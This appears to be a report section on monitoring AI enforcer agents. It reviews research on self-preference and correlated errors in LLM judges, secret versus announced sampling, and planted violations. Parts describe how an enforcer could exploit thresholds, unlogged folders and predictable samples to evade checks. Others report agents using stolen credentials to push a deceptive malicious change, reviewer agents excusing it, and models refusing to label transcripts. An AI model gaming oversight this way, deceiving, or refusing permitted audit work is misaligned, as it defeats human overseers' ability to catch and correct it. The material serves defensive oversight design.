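Khullar and colleagues note that this leniency resembles collusion between AI systems, although the models they tested are very unlikely to be scheming. So if one of the company's enforcers clears its own bad decision, that is poor evidence that it is scheming.

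### Telling the reviewer who the author is

In the same experiments, directly telling models who wrote the code made little difference. Their ratings of an insecure patch typically stayed within half a point out of ten, whether the prompt attributed it to them, attributed it to another model or named no author.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that labels shift scores. To prevent writing style from revealing the author, the researchers had ten models each pick 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

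For the label test, the researchers paired selections that a judge had already scored almost equally, one its own and one from another model. They showed each selection twice, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the "other" label, whether or not the label was true. All ten judges scored selections higher under the "own" label, and six both raised scores under that label and lowered them under the other.

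The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because a shift of 0.43 on a seven-point scale is about 7% of the range, and half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. Khullar and colleagues call the effect of labels weak because they compare it with the much larger effect of placing the action in the model's own conversation. Chae and colleagues did not vary the conversation, and they say it is unknown whether the indirect clues in real systems have the same effect as the labels they used.

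The task probably matters too. Whether a story is original is largely a matter of taste, so a label can influence the score more than it can for a patch with an obvious security hole. When Chae and colleagues repeated the label test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by only about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale and lowered feasibility scores.

The company should remove authors' names from what its reviewers read, because the reviewers don't need them. But this will not help much if a reviewer sees the action as part of its own conversation.

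### Self-preference under blind review

It is less clear whether models favour their own work when nothing tells them who produced it. Chae and colleagues found that they did not. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores, but the models that chose well received high scores from nearly every judge. After the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and each judge's strictness, the gap shrank to 0.003 points. That figure leaves out two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores. With those two included, the gap was 0.18 points in one statistical model and not significant in another that let it vary between judges.

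Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, reached the opposite conclusion. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who wrote them. The researchers compared ranks for the same answer:

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

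On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. All eight judges did this, but the effect ranged from 0.32 to 2.94 places. It was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. Revealing the names reduced the overall effect by about 8%.

Comparing a model's ranking of its own answer with other judges' rankings of the same answer helps separate favouritism from answer quality. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99% of its competitors', but the other judges also ranked them best. One Qwen model placed its answers above only 19% of its competitors', which could suggest that it didn't favour itself, yet the other judges ranked those answers even lower.

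Writing style could explain why the two studies disagree, since Ansari and colleagues' judges read full answers, while Chae and colleagues' judges read sentences that no model had written for the task. Another possibility is that a model makes the same medical error when answering and when judging, and so rewards its own wrong answers. Ansari and colleagues can't yet rule this out, because doctors have not finished reviewing the answers.

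An enforcer's log contains tool calls, which leave little room for style, and written justifications, which leave a lot. A reviewer is therefore more likely to favour its own model when judging the justifications than when judging the tool calls.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt many earlier measurements of self-preference. A model that got a question wrong often can't tell which answer is right either, so it may choose its own wrong answer almost by guessing. To separate guessing from self-preference, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and checked whether the judge's choice changed. On a reading test, for example, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 33.5% chance, on average, of being the better answer, and other models' wrong answers about 41%.

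When this control was applied to four earlier studies, the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 90% of the measured self-preference. About half of the results stayed statistically significant, so the control did not eliminate the bias.

### Reducing self-preference

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, measured self-preference in 20 models using pairs of answers of nearly equal quality. More capable models were often no fairer, and some were worse, so the company can't count on an upgrade to fix the problem. The bias fell by an average of 31.5% when the judge compared the answers on separate qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, instead of making one overall choice.

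The company could similarly split "Was this decision acceptable?" into narrower questions, such as whether a valid ticket existed and whether the enforcer opened only the mailboxes listed in the ticket. Narrower questions also make the reviewer's answers easier for a person to check.

Small changes of wording can also reduce self-preference. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that replacing two words in an answer with synonyms made judges worse at recognising their own answers and less likely to prefer those that were wrong. The company could have a program reword an enforcer's written explanations before review, but it must keep the original tool calls and log entries, because changing a word there could change the facts.

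The evidence on whether reasoning reduces self-preference is mixed. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that long reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, meaning a model's preference for its own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of a benefit once they added their control. Khullar and colleagues' null result concerns self-attribution, so it does not directly contradict the 2025 finding. Reasoning may help a reviewer work out the right answer without making it more critical of what looks like its own action.

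### Favouring related models

A reviewer that never sees its own model's work could still favour work from a related model. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of openly available models in 9,312 comparisons. Support for a family's answers was 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points higher from judges in that family than from judges in other families.

The measured bias depended heavily on the comparison. When the researchers kept the answers' family fixed and changed the judge, Qwen and Yi each showed a bias of 7.6 points. When they instead compared how a judge treated its own family with how it treated the others, Qwen's bias appeared to be 16 points and Yi's almost zero, because Qwen wrote better answers.

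Familiar wording may explain much of the preference. Judges found text from their own family about twice as easy to predict, word by word, and accounting for this reduced the measured effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues claim only an association between familiarity and the preference.

Other studies found little or no such favouritism. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to child-safety risks, found no strong tendency among leading models to pass responses from their own family more often. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted human scores from the judges' scores and found no favouritism in any of three model families. The bias probably depends on the models and the task, so the company has to measure it for its own reviewers.

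Using a reviewer from another family still has advantages. According to *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a second reviewer from the same family recovered only a fraction of the accuracy a biased judge had lost. The best reviewer from another family varied with the type of bias, which is another reason to test candidates on the company's own cases.

### When two reviewers miss the same breach

Even a perfectly fair second reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of breaches. If their errors are independent, the share that gets past both is:

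0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, or 4%

If the second reviewer misses 70% of what the first missed, the share is:

0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14, or 14%

Out of 1,000 breaches, 140 would get past both reviewers instead of 40. Each reviewer's own miss rate is still 20%, so the company would not notice the difference if it tested them separately.

The 70% in this example is not far from what researchers have measured. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. For two reviewers with the same miss rate m and an error correlation r, the share that both miss is:

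m² + r × m × (1 − m)

With m = 0.20 and r = 0.56, the result is about 13%. The company's reviewers would look for breaches instead of comparing responses, so their correlation could be quite different.

Another way to express the problem is the effective number of judges, the number of independent judges that would supply as much information:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For the three models, this gives 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 effective votes. A majority vote among them was right 93% of the time, hardly better than each model alone. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the same formula to nine models from seven families and got about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but those people disagreed widely on some items, so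 a few of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

Buying the second reviewer from another supplier is not enough to make its errors independent of the first reviewer's, even if it uses a different model. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, errors were about as correlated between leading models from different suppliers (0.42) as among Google's Gemini models (0.40). *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and decision models, a cheaper kind of AI judge.

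Weaker models' errors were far less correlated with those of the leading models, at only 0.07. But a majority vote of five weaker and six leading models was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the three leading models from different suppliers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that a lower correlation does not always mean fewer shared errors. If the company replaced the second reviewer in the example with one whose errors were independent but which missed 80% of breaches, 16% of breaches would get past both reviewers instead of 14%.

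A capable second model can still help. Song planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 64 of them, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 and missed the other 65. The mixed pair did not clearly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement could have come as much from GPT-5.4's ability as from its being a different model.

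The company should choose the second reviewer that misses the fewest of the breaches the first one misses. People still need to check a sample of the actions that both reviewers judge harmless.

### METR's experience with AI reviewers

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Its staff could not read that much, so they gave most of the work to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) openly describes how the agents performed.

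Some of the mistakes were ordinary. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR's staff did not notice the missing data for some time and expect that other errors remain. They tried to check the work by hand, but the agents wrote well over a thousand pages that were often hard to follow.

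Less obviously, the analysis agents often adopted the view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, the reviewed agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with an innocent-sounding description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked another analysis agent to look again, that agent suggested the first account might have been too harsh, because the reviewed agent had approval from the other agents in the attack.

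METR did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but doubts that it would have noticed a lie. The same model ran about 5% of the agents involved in the attack, and another OpenAI model ran nearly all the rest. The charitable accounts might therefore reflect a preference for itself and related models, but METR can't confirm this because it did not run the same transcripts through another developer's model. A reviewer from any family might adopt the reasoning in a transcript after reading millions of words of it.

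METR believes a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, and that better instructions to the agents helped somewhat. It also says the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. The company is in a similar position, with 200,000 enforcer actions a month. It could have one reviewer list what an enforcer did, using only the tool calls, and a second compare that list with the rules, before either reads the enforcer's reasons.

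In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) took up METR's concerns and tested AI auditors on transcripts that people had labelled. They focused on how much misbehaviour the auditors could detect and left open whether a model can faithfully audit another from the same company.

### A test for bias

The company can test its own reviewers for all four problems. Suppose its enforcers run on model A, and it is considering model B, from another developer, as a second reviewer.

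1. Collect recent actions by agents running on each model, including both breaches and permitted actions. Produce new ones for each test, because old examples can hide self-attribution bias.
2. Have two people label each action without knowing which model took it. Set aside any action on which they can't agree.
3. Give every action to both reviewers in a fresh context, with the same wording and no author. Then repeat this with the action labelled as the reviewer's own work and as another model's.
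4. Ask each reviewer about its own model's actions again, this time in the conversations that produced them.
5. Count the misses and false alarms in each version, and the breaches that both reviewers missed.

The human labels in the second step will contain some errors. Two trained annotators in Awuni and colleagues' study agreed on which response was better in only 266 of 400 cases. Annotators should agree more often on exact rules, such as whether a ticket existed. The company should record a reviewer's refusals separately from its clearances. Hall and Thompson found that two models they tried, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts at all.

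The difference between a reviewer's miss rates in the third and fourth steps, for the same actions, measures self-attribution bias. Self-preference takes more care, because one model's breaches may simply be harder to spot. Here are invented results for 100 breaches by each model, reviewed in a fresh context with no author:

| | Missed by reviewer A | Missed by reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 breaches by model A | 30 | 22 |
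| 100 breaches by model B | 20 | 18 |

Reviewer A missed ten more of its own model's breaches than of model B's. But reviewer B also missed four more of model A's, which suggests that those were harder to detect. The remaining difference is six percentage points:

(30 − 20) − (22 − 18) = 6

This figure combines any favouritism by reviewer A towards model A with any by reviewer B towards model B. A third reviewer from another family would help separate the two. To tell self-preference from family preference, the company can add breaches by a smaller model from A's developer and check whether reviewer A is lenient towards those too.

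With only 100 breaches by each model, the six-point difference could easily be due to chance. If the four miss rates were independent, its standard error would be about eight points. Reducing that to three points would take about 770 breaches by each model, although fewer may be enough because both reviewers judge the same actions. The company can get that many only by having agents commit breaches on purpose in a closed test system.

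If the larger test confirms the difference, reviewer A should not make the final decision on actions by model A. The company should repeat the test whenever either model changes, since the results for one version may not apply to the next.

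## Limiting what the enforcer can gain from knowing how checks work

Even an unbiased reviewer catches little if the enforcer knows which of its actions the reviewer will read. In the course of its job, an enforcer can learn things that a working agent would have to guess:

- It knows the thresholds. An enforcer that flags mail scoring 75 or more knows that a message scoring 74 will pass.
- It may be able to see the sampling plan, which determines which actions get a second look and when.
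- It finds out which folders, tools or channels never produce log entries.
- It can learn reviewers' habits from old cases, for example that one reviewer rarely opens attachments.

An enforcer has to know the thresholds it applies to working agents, but the monitor that checks the enforcer can hold a separate threshold for the enforcer's own actions. The enforcer never needs to know the sampling plan for its own work. If a folder is unlogged, the company should start logging it rather than try to hide it, because the enforcer will find it sooner or later.

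### When secret checks deter more than announced ones

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Edward Lazear asked whether police should announce where they are checking for speeding and concluded that the answer depends on how burdensome it is for people to do the right thing. The working-paper version, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), sets out a simple model in which G police officers each patrol one mile of a Z-mile road. Speeding is worth V per mile to a driver, and the fine is K.

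If the officers' locations are secret, the chance of getting caught on any given mile is G/Z, so the expected fine is:

K × G ÷ Z

Drivers obey the limit everywhere when this is more than V and speed everywhere when it is less. If the police announce their locations and K is more than V, drivers obey the limit on the G patrolled miles and speed on all the others.

The same arithmetic applies to one of the company's enforcers, which takes 10,000 actions a month. Suppose reviewers check 10% of them, and the enforcer gains something from each breach, such as a shorter queue. If the penalty is 20 times that gain, the expected penalty under secret checks is 0.10 × 20, or twice the gain. If the penalty is five times the gain, the expected penalty is half the gain.

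| Penalty | Expected penalty if checks are secret | Actions on which secret checks deter a breach | Actions on which known checks deter a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times the gain | 2 times the gain | All 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 times the gain | 0.5 times the gain | None | 1,000 |

At a checking rate of 10%, secret checks work only if the penalty is more than ten times the gain. At a rate of 1%, the penalty must be more than 100 times the gain.

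An enforcer that can read the sampling plan knows which of its actions will be checked, an advantage the working agents lack. With the larger penalty, working agents that face the same 10% rate would still obey the rules in every action, while the enforcer could profitably break them in the 9,000 of its 10,000 actions that go unchecked.

Lazear's general version allows partial disclosure. With the smaller penalty, the reviewers could announce that they will draw all 1,000 checks at random from a named 40% of the enforcer's actions. Each of those actions then has a 25% chance of being checked, so the expected penalty is 1.25 times the gain from a breach. This deters breaches on 4,000 actions instead of 1,000. The California Highway Patrol used a similar approach on the July 4 weekend of 2004, when it announced that it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of Interstate 80.

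The best choice also depends on how much the enforcer can gain from a breach. Suppose 300 of its actions release payments or change permissions, and a breach in one of these gains it as much as 15 ordinary breaches. A penalty equal to the gain from 20 ordinary breaches would not deter such a breach at a 10% checking rate, because the expected penalty would equal the gain from only two. If the reviewers check all 300 actions, the penalty is certain and outweighs the gain. They then have 700 checks left for the other 9,700 actions, a rate of about 7%. At that rate, the expected penalty is still about 1.4 times the gain from an ordinary breach. The company could announce that it checks every payment and permission change and keep the rest of the sample secret.

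The number of breaches caught is a poor way to compare secret checks with known ones. With the smaller penalty, the enforcer would breach on all 10,000 actions under secret checks, and the reviewers would catch 1,000 of those breaches. Under known checks it would breach on only 9,000, but the reviewers would catch none. Lazear finds the same conflict in tax audits, where secret audits that deter nobody can bring in more money than announced ones because of the fines.

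The model assumes that the agent weighs the penalty against the gain, knows roughly how likely a check is, and always gets caught when a reviewer checks a breach. The last assumption is easy to relax. If reviewers miss 40% of the breaches they examine, the expected penalty in the first example falls from 2 to 1.2 times the gain. Whether penalties influence AI agents at all is a separate, harder question.

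If penalties don't deter AI enforcers, announced checks lose their advantage, but the company still has a reason to keep its random samples secret. A sample that the enforcer can't identify shows how it behaves in the rest of its work. If the enforcer can tell which cases are sampled, the sample may show only how it behaves when it expects a check, and any miss rate calculated from it would then be too low.

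### Share trading by SEC staff

Staff at the SEC, the US securities regulator, can know that a company is under investigation before investors do. According to Fortune's *Does the SEC force its employees to insider trade* (2014), SEC staff did not need approval to trade shares before 2009, although the agency had long banned some practices, such as short-selling. In March 2009 the agency's inspector general reported questionable trading by two lawyers in the enforcement division, and later told Congress that the SEC had no system for tracking and auditing its employees' trades.

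*Stock Trades of SEC Employees* (2017), Rajgopal and White's summary of their research, describes the stricter rules that followed. From August 2010, employees could not trade shares in companies under SEC investigation, needed approval before each trade, and had to tell their brokers to send the SEC details of every transaction. The agency could then compare the trades employees requested with the trades they made. It also hired an outside firm to monitor the trades.

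The better records also made it possible to study the trades. Rajgopal and White (2017), in *Stock Trades of Securities and Exchange Commission Employees*, examined about 7,200 trades from 2009 to 2011. They calculated that a portfolio betting on the US stocks employees bought and against those they sold would have earned about 8.5% a year more than its risks would predict, mainly because the stocks employees sold did badly afterwards. Business Insider's *SEC Employees Are Freakishly Good Stock Traders* adds that employees sold more as an enforcement action approached, while selling in the wider market stayed much the same.

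Rajgopal told Emory Business that the researchers had considered luck, skill and non-public information as explanations. Skilled traders should do well on purchases as well as sales, which counts against skill. The SEC offers a more innocent explanation, that employees must sell their shares in a company before working on a case against it. This could produce well-timed sales even if nobody meant to profit. Rajgopal and White question whether the policy is reasonable, and an employee who sells because of it still avoids a loss that other shareholders suffer.

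The data contain no names, job descriptions or complete portfolios, so nobody can tell whether the sellers worked on the cases concerned. Rajgopal told InvestmentNews that the analysis did not prove misconduct but made it likely that "something is going on". The SEC also has no comparable records from before 2009, so the study can't show whether pre-approval reduced trading on inside information.

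The SEC's explanation is still useful to the company because it shows how a rule against conflicts of interest can create an opportunity to gain. When the company assigns an enforcer to a case, it should freeze the enforcer's other dealings with the agents involved instead of asking the enforcer to finish them first.

Pre-approval can also leak information. If employees can't trade shares in companies under investigation, a refusal suggests that there is an investigation. An enforcer could learn about a confidential case in the same way, by asking for access and noting which requests fail. A broader ban reveals less. Since 2010 the SEC has barred its staff from owning any bank shares, so staff learn nothing about a particular bank when they are refused permission to buy its shares. The company could similarly bar an enforcer from approving any payment to the suppliers it monitors, whether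 or not a case is open.

### Police drivers under automated checks

Police officers know more than most drivers about how much speeding their colleagues tolerate. DriveSmartBC's *Police Ticketing the Police* describes an officer in British Columbia who set his cruise control to 130 km/h because he understood this to be the usual tolerance. The tolerance gave him no defence. The court found that he had no enforcement purpose that justified the speed and had not done the required risk assessment, and convicted him.

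Speed cameras check officers' driving without relying on a colleague to stop them. For *S-COP-LAWS, CONT'D* (2019), Streetsblog NYC looked up tickets for more than 800 private cars parked in spaces reserved for police and 100 cars parked on two residential streets. At least one ticket for a serious moving violation, such as speeding or running a red light, turned up for 58% of the cars in police spaces and 36% of the cars on the residential streets.

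A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but the two groups may differ in other ways. Officers who drive to work probably pass more cameras than residents who leave their cars at home. Streetsblog NYC's *Reckless Cop Got 41 Speeding and Red Light Tickets* notes that a camera ticket goes to the car's owner, regardless of who was driving. The site campaigns for safer streets, and it chose the residential streets itself.

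The comparison is weak evidence that officers exploited their knowledge of enforcement, since drivers who did that well would get fewer tickets. Weak consequences may be a better explanation. *To Protect And Swerve* (Trotter, 2026) reports that one officer had 547 speeding tickets and was still on the force. The city had earlier planned to have each precinct's integrity officer review camera tickets before renewing an officer's parking permit, but it backed away from the plan, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Another Retreat* (2020).

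Streetsblog NYC's *New York's Fined-est* (2026) reports that a police commander can have an on-duty speeding ticket dismissed by showing, from dispatch records and other sources, that police work made the speeding necessary. Otherwise the driver is supposed to pay. One unmarked car had almost $38,000 in unpaid speed and red-light tickets that the department never had dismissed. *Speeding police get off* (Shankleman, 2007) reports that the force in South Yorkshire, England, dropped camera cases against on-duty officers because it had not identified the drivers. If the company's enforcers shared one account, it would likewise be unable to tell which of them had broken a rule.

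The strongest results come from Florida, where a newspaper used a check that officers apparently had not considered. Kestin and Maines, reporters at the Sun Sentinel, obtained a year of toll records for police cars, measured the distances between toll points and calculated average speeds. Almost 800 officers from a dozen agencies had driven at 90 to 130 mph, many of them on their way to or from work. *South Florida cops are hitting the brakes, new data show* (Sun Sentinel, 2012) reported 84% fewer high-speed incidents in the months after the newspaper published these findings than in the same period a year earlier.

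Emergency calls explain some of the speeding. In *Investigation reveals cops speeding before, after work* (2012), the Orlando television station Local 6 compared 198 fast trips by public vehicles with call records. Almost half of the trips at 90 to 99 mph were responses to calls, but only five of the 26 trips at 100 mph or more were.

The 84% drop probably had several causes. Officers now knew that toll records could show their speed, but their agencies had also opened internal investigations, and the story had embarrassed them in public. Some may have slowed down only on toll roads.

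Even so, the toll check did not depend on secrecy. It covered nearly every trip between two toll points, so an officer who knew about it could not pick out the unchecked trips on those roads. In Lazear's model, too, secrecy adds nothing when the share checked is close to 100%. If a program can check a rule on all 200,000 enforcer actions, the company can tell the enforcers exactly how the program works.

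Where checks are sparser, hidden ones detect more offences, but visible ones may do more to change behaviour nearby. *Use of marked vs unmarked road policing vehicles and rates of offence detection* (2026) found that unmarked police sedans detected 23% more offences a day than marked cars, but notes that unmarked patrols do not reduce speeds locally. According to New York City's own review, daily violations at its speed cameras have fallen 94% since 2014. The European Commission's *Speed enforcement* (2021) recommends mixing highly visible and less visible checks that drivers can't easily predict or avoid.

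### Keeping the sample out of the enforcer's reach

The most useful safeguard is to draw the sample where the enforcer can neither see nor influence it. Keeping only the contents of a check secret may not be enough. *Testing, Crime and Punishment* (Figlio, 2005) compared the punishments in 41,803 school incidents that had each led to the suspension of two students. The schools knew when tests would take place and which year groups would take them. They always punished low-performing students more harshly than high-performing ones, but the gap grew during the testing period, and only in the year groups due for testing. Schools could use suspensions to keep weaker students out of the test without knowing any of the questions.

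An enforcer could distort a sample in a similar way if it could merge, close or relabel its cases before the draw. Internal audit should therefore copy the whole log each night and have a program pick entries at random from the copy, which the enforcer can't change. Copying everything also hides which entries the reviewers chose, because they don't have to request particular records. If reviewers need more evidence on a case, they can request the same evidence on several others that they don't intend to read. These precautions also help conceal planted violations.

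### Splitting knowledge and rotating duties

The company can also split up what its enforcers know. One enforcer could have the thresholds for mail and another those for payments, while neither can see how the company checks the enforcers' work. When the enforcers are people, anyone who wants all of this information has to persuade a colleague to help, and the colleague may refuse or report the request.

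Splitting knowledge of the checks is weaker among AI agents that share a memory. If all 20 enforcers read and write the same store of notes, each can read what the others record. They can still open notes they have been instructed not to open, so the company has to separate the stores and control access to each.

Separate stores don't stop one copy of a model from predicting what another copy will do. Suppose one enforcer picks the cases that look suspicious enough for a second check. Another copy of the same model, given similar instructions, would probably pick many of the same cases, so it could predict the sample without receiving any message. A random number generator should select the cases instead. Using models from different suppliers would also help, though probably less than it seems, since such models often make the same errors.

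Rotating an enforcer's duties makes some of its knowledge out of date. If it changes departments every three months, what it learned about the finance reviewers becomes less useful once it moves to customer service. But Gujarat limited how long an auditor could work for the same plant, and its auditors still filed false reports, so rotation can't make up for a bad incentive.

Rotating AI enforcers does little unless the company also clears or replaces their memory, and even then the next enforcer may have the same tendencies if it runs on the same model. A newly assigned enforcer also knows less about what is normal in the department and may raise more false alarms. Rotating the reviewers and varying the times of their checks is often easier.

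### Checking outcomes

A check can cover procedures, meaning whether the enforcer followed the required steps, or outcomes, meaning what happened afterwards. The Florida reporters checked outcomes when they calculated how fast officers had driven, regardless of whether they had permission to speed. A bill introduced in New York in March 2026 would make this kind of outcome check routine. According to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 780* (2026), the police would have to record the speed of every police vehicle in motion, compare it with the limit along the route, and publish daily maps of where vehicles went too fast.

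The company could compare the payments its enforcers cleared with the bank's records and suppliers' invoices. If customer data turned up outside the company, it could also trace the data to the enforcer that let it through. An enforcer gains little from knowing about these checks, because the easiest way to pass them is usually to make the right decision.

However, outcomes often appear too late, and someone still has to work out who caused them. The SEC study found a suspicious pattern in the returns but could not connect it to anyone's work. Some breaches, such as an enforcer opening a customer's file without a good reason, have no visible outcome. The company should use outcomes to check payments and leaks, and rely on the random sample of log entries to check access to personal data.

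### Publishing the rule but not the sampling plan

This secrecy conflicts with the basic principle that those bound by rules should know them. An enforcer can't follow a standard it has never seen, and the people responsible for it can't contest a finding without knowing what the enforcer should have done. Secrecy can also protect the people who run the checks. U.S. Bank's managers hid their alert caps from the regulator, and this served the bank rather than the public.

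In *The Algorithm Game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) examine how people change their behaviour to get better results from automated decisions, and how the systems' operators counter them, in areas such as credit scoring and criminal investigation. They show that the law already encourages some of these moves and discourages others, with mixed effects on accuracy, fairness, efficiency and personal autonomy. On this view, neither secrecy nor disclosure is always right.

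*Strategic Games and Algorithmic Transparency* (2019), a draft reply, calls their article one of the few serious attempts to analyse the problem but says it does not examine in depth when disclosure will lead to gaming. In the published version, *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg offer three tests: how closely the thing measured matches what the decision-maker cares about, how easily people can change it, and whether the change leads to a wrong decision. The paper concludes that blanket warnings about gaming are overblown and that useful disclosure is often possible.

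The ticket rule shows how the tests work. A ticket number is only loosely related to a good reason for access. If the check looks only for a number, an enforcer that can create tickets can supply one, and the check will clear access it should have refused. Disclosing this check would do harm, but so would continuing to use it, so the company should improve it by comparing each ticket with the customer request behind it. A check that confirms the enforcer opened only the mailboxes named in its ticket passes all three tests, and an enforcer that changes its behaviour to satisfy that check is obeying the rule.

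Burk (2021) is more pessimistic about disclosure, and argues that transparency can aggravate the worst social effects of algorithmic scoring in law. Burk is concerned with scores applied to people, but an enforcer that knows exactly how its own score is calculated might also try to raise its score at the expense of doing its job well.

The company can avoid much of the conflict by separating the rule from the sampling plan. It can publish the rule, the penalty, the name of whoever reviews breaches and the way to appeal. The enforcer then knows everything it needs to comply, and it isn't entitled to know which of its actions a reviewer will read. Similarly, drivers in Lazear's model know the fine and the chance of getting caught, but not where the officers are. Lazear writes that secret tax audits amount to entrapment only in hindsight, because taxpayers know beforehand that an audit may catch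 them, and weigh the probability and the fine.

Whether the company should publish the overall share of actions it checks depends on the penalty. In the first example, telling agents that reviewers check 10% of actions reinforces the deterrent. If the penalty is only five times the gain, agents can work out from the same figure that they would gain on average from a breach. The company could hide the figure, but agents might infer it from experience, so raising the share above 20% or increasing the penalty is safer.

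Thresholds are harder to classify because they can act as rules. New York's cameras issue tickets only to cars travelling more than 10 mph over the limit, and a driver who knows this may treat the higher speed as the real limit. The company can publish its rule and state that exceeding it is a breach even when it triggers no check. The threshold for the enforcers' own actions should be in a part of the exemption register that the approver and internal audit can read but the enforcers can't.

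If the sample is secret, internal audit can still cheat, for instance by choosing only harmless entries, but a hash can prevent this. Before each month begins, internal audit sends the board a hash of its selection program and a long random number called a seed. After the reviews, it reveals both, and anyone with access to the log can rerun the draw to confirm that it produces the same sample. To stop audit staff from working out the sample in advance, the program can combine the seed with a public lottery number drawn after the log has closed.

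## Testing whether the enforcer catches and reports violations

A secret random sample shows how the enforcers behave in ordinary work, but it contains very few breaches. If 200 of the company's 200,000 enforcer actions a month break a rule, a 1% sample will include about two of them, too few to measure how often anyone notices a breach. Overseers can solve this problem by planting violations, because they can insert as many as they need and know where each one is.

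The company needs to find out separately whether an enforcer catches breaches by working agents and whether the company catches breaches by the enforcer. To test the enforcer's work, internal audit can have a working agent send an email containing an invented customer's details. To test the checks on the enforcer, the auditors can have a test copy of an enforcer open a mailbox its ticket does not cover, and see whether the monitor or a reviewer notices. Good results on one test are little evidence about the other, since an enforcer that catches every leak may still browse mail without a reason.

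An enforcer can also catch a breach without reporting it. Suppose internal audit plants 100 rule-breaking emails. The log shows that the enforcer opened 97 of them and judged 85 to be breaches, but only 60 reports reached a person. Of the 40 missing reports, 25 were lost after detection, so finding the cap or filter that stopped them would help more than a better model.

### Giving the monitor something to find

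In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), the economist David Rahman uses planted violations to solve the problem of how to pay a monitor when checking takes effort and nobody else sees what the monitor saw. A 2010 draft by Rahman begins with Ann, a restaurant owner who has no time to count the till herself. She hires Bob to count it every night and report whether it matches the bills.

The obvious ways to pay Bob all fail. If he gets a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he can report one every night without counting. If he gets a bonus for reporting no mismatch, he can report that every night without counting too. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie, but no reason to count either.

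Rahman solves this by having Ann occasionally take money from the till without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob therefore has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

A second example adds the worker. Friday works, Robinson monitors him, and an owner pays both. If Friday always worked, Robinson would have nothing to find and would stop checking, and then Friday would stop working. So the owner sometimes secretly tells Friday to slack off, and pays Robinson only when Robinson's report matches what the owner told Friday to do.

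Suppose checking costs Robinson effort worth $1, and the owner tells Friday to slack off on 5% of days. Under Rahman's formula, Robinson earns 1 ÷ 0.05 = $20 for correctly reporting a slack day and 1 ÷ 0.95, or about $1.05, for correctly reporting a working day. His average daily gain is then:

- If he checks: 0.95 × $1.05 + 0.05 × $20 − $1 = $1
- If he always reports "worked" without checking: 0.95 × $1.05 = $1
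- If he always reports "slacked" without checking: 0.05 × $20 = $1

Guessing earns no more than checking, and slightly higher payments would make checking the better choice. The owner loses some of Friday's work on slack days, but Rahman notes that Friday could instead give a harmless signal, such as changing the colour of his socks. Similarly, a planted email can avoid exposing real customer data if it contains an invented customer's details and goes to an address that the company controls.

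Rahman also answers the worry that every monitor needs another monitor. Suppose Robinson finds a shortcut. If his reports would match those from proper checking, whatever Friday did, the shortcut still catches Friday and nobody needs to prevent it. If the reports would sometimes differ, the owner can tell Friday to do whatever exposes the difference. Robinson might take a shortcut within the shortcut, but with a finite number of choices this process has to end. An enforcer that reads only half of each email is therefore a problem only if breaches can appear in the other half, and planted breaches there would reveal the shortcut.

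### Conditions for the result

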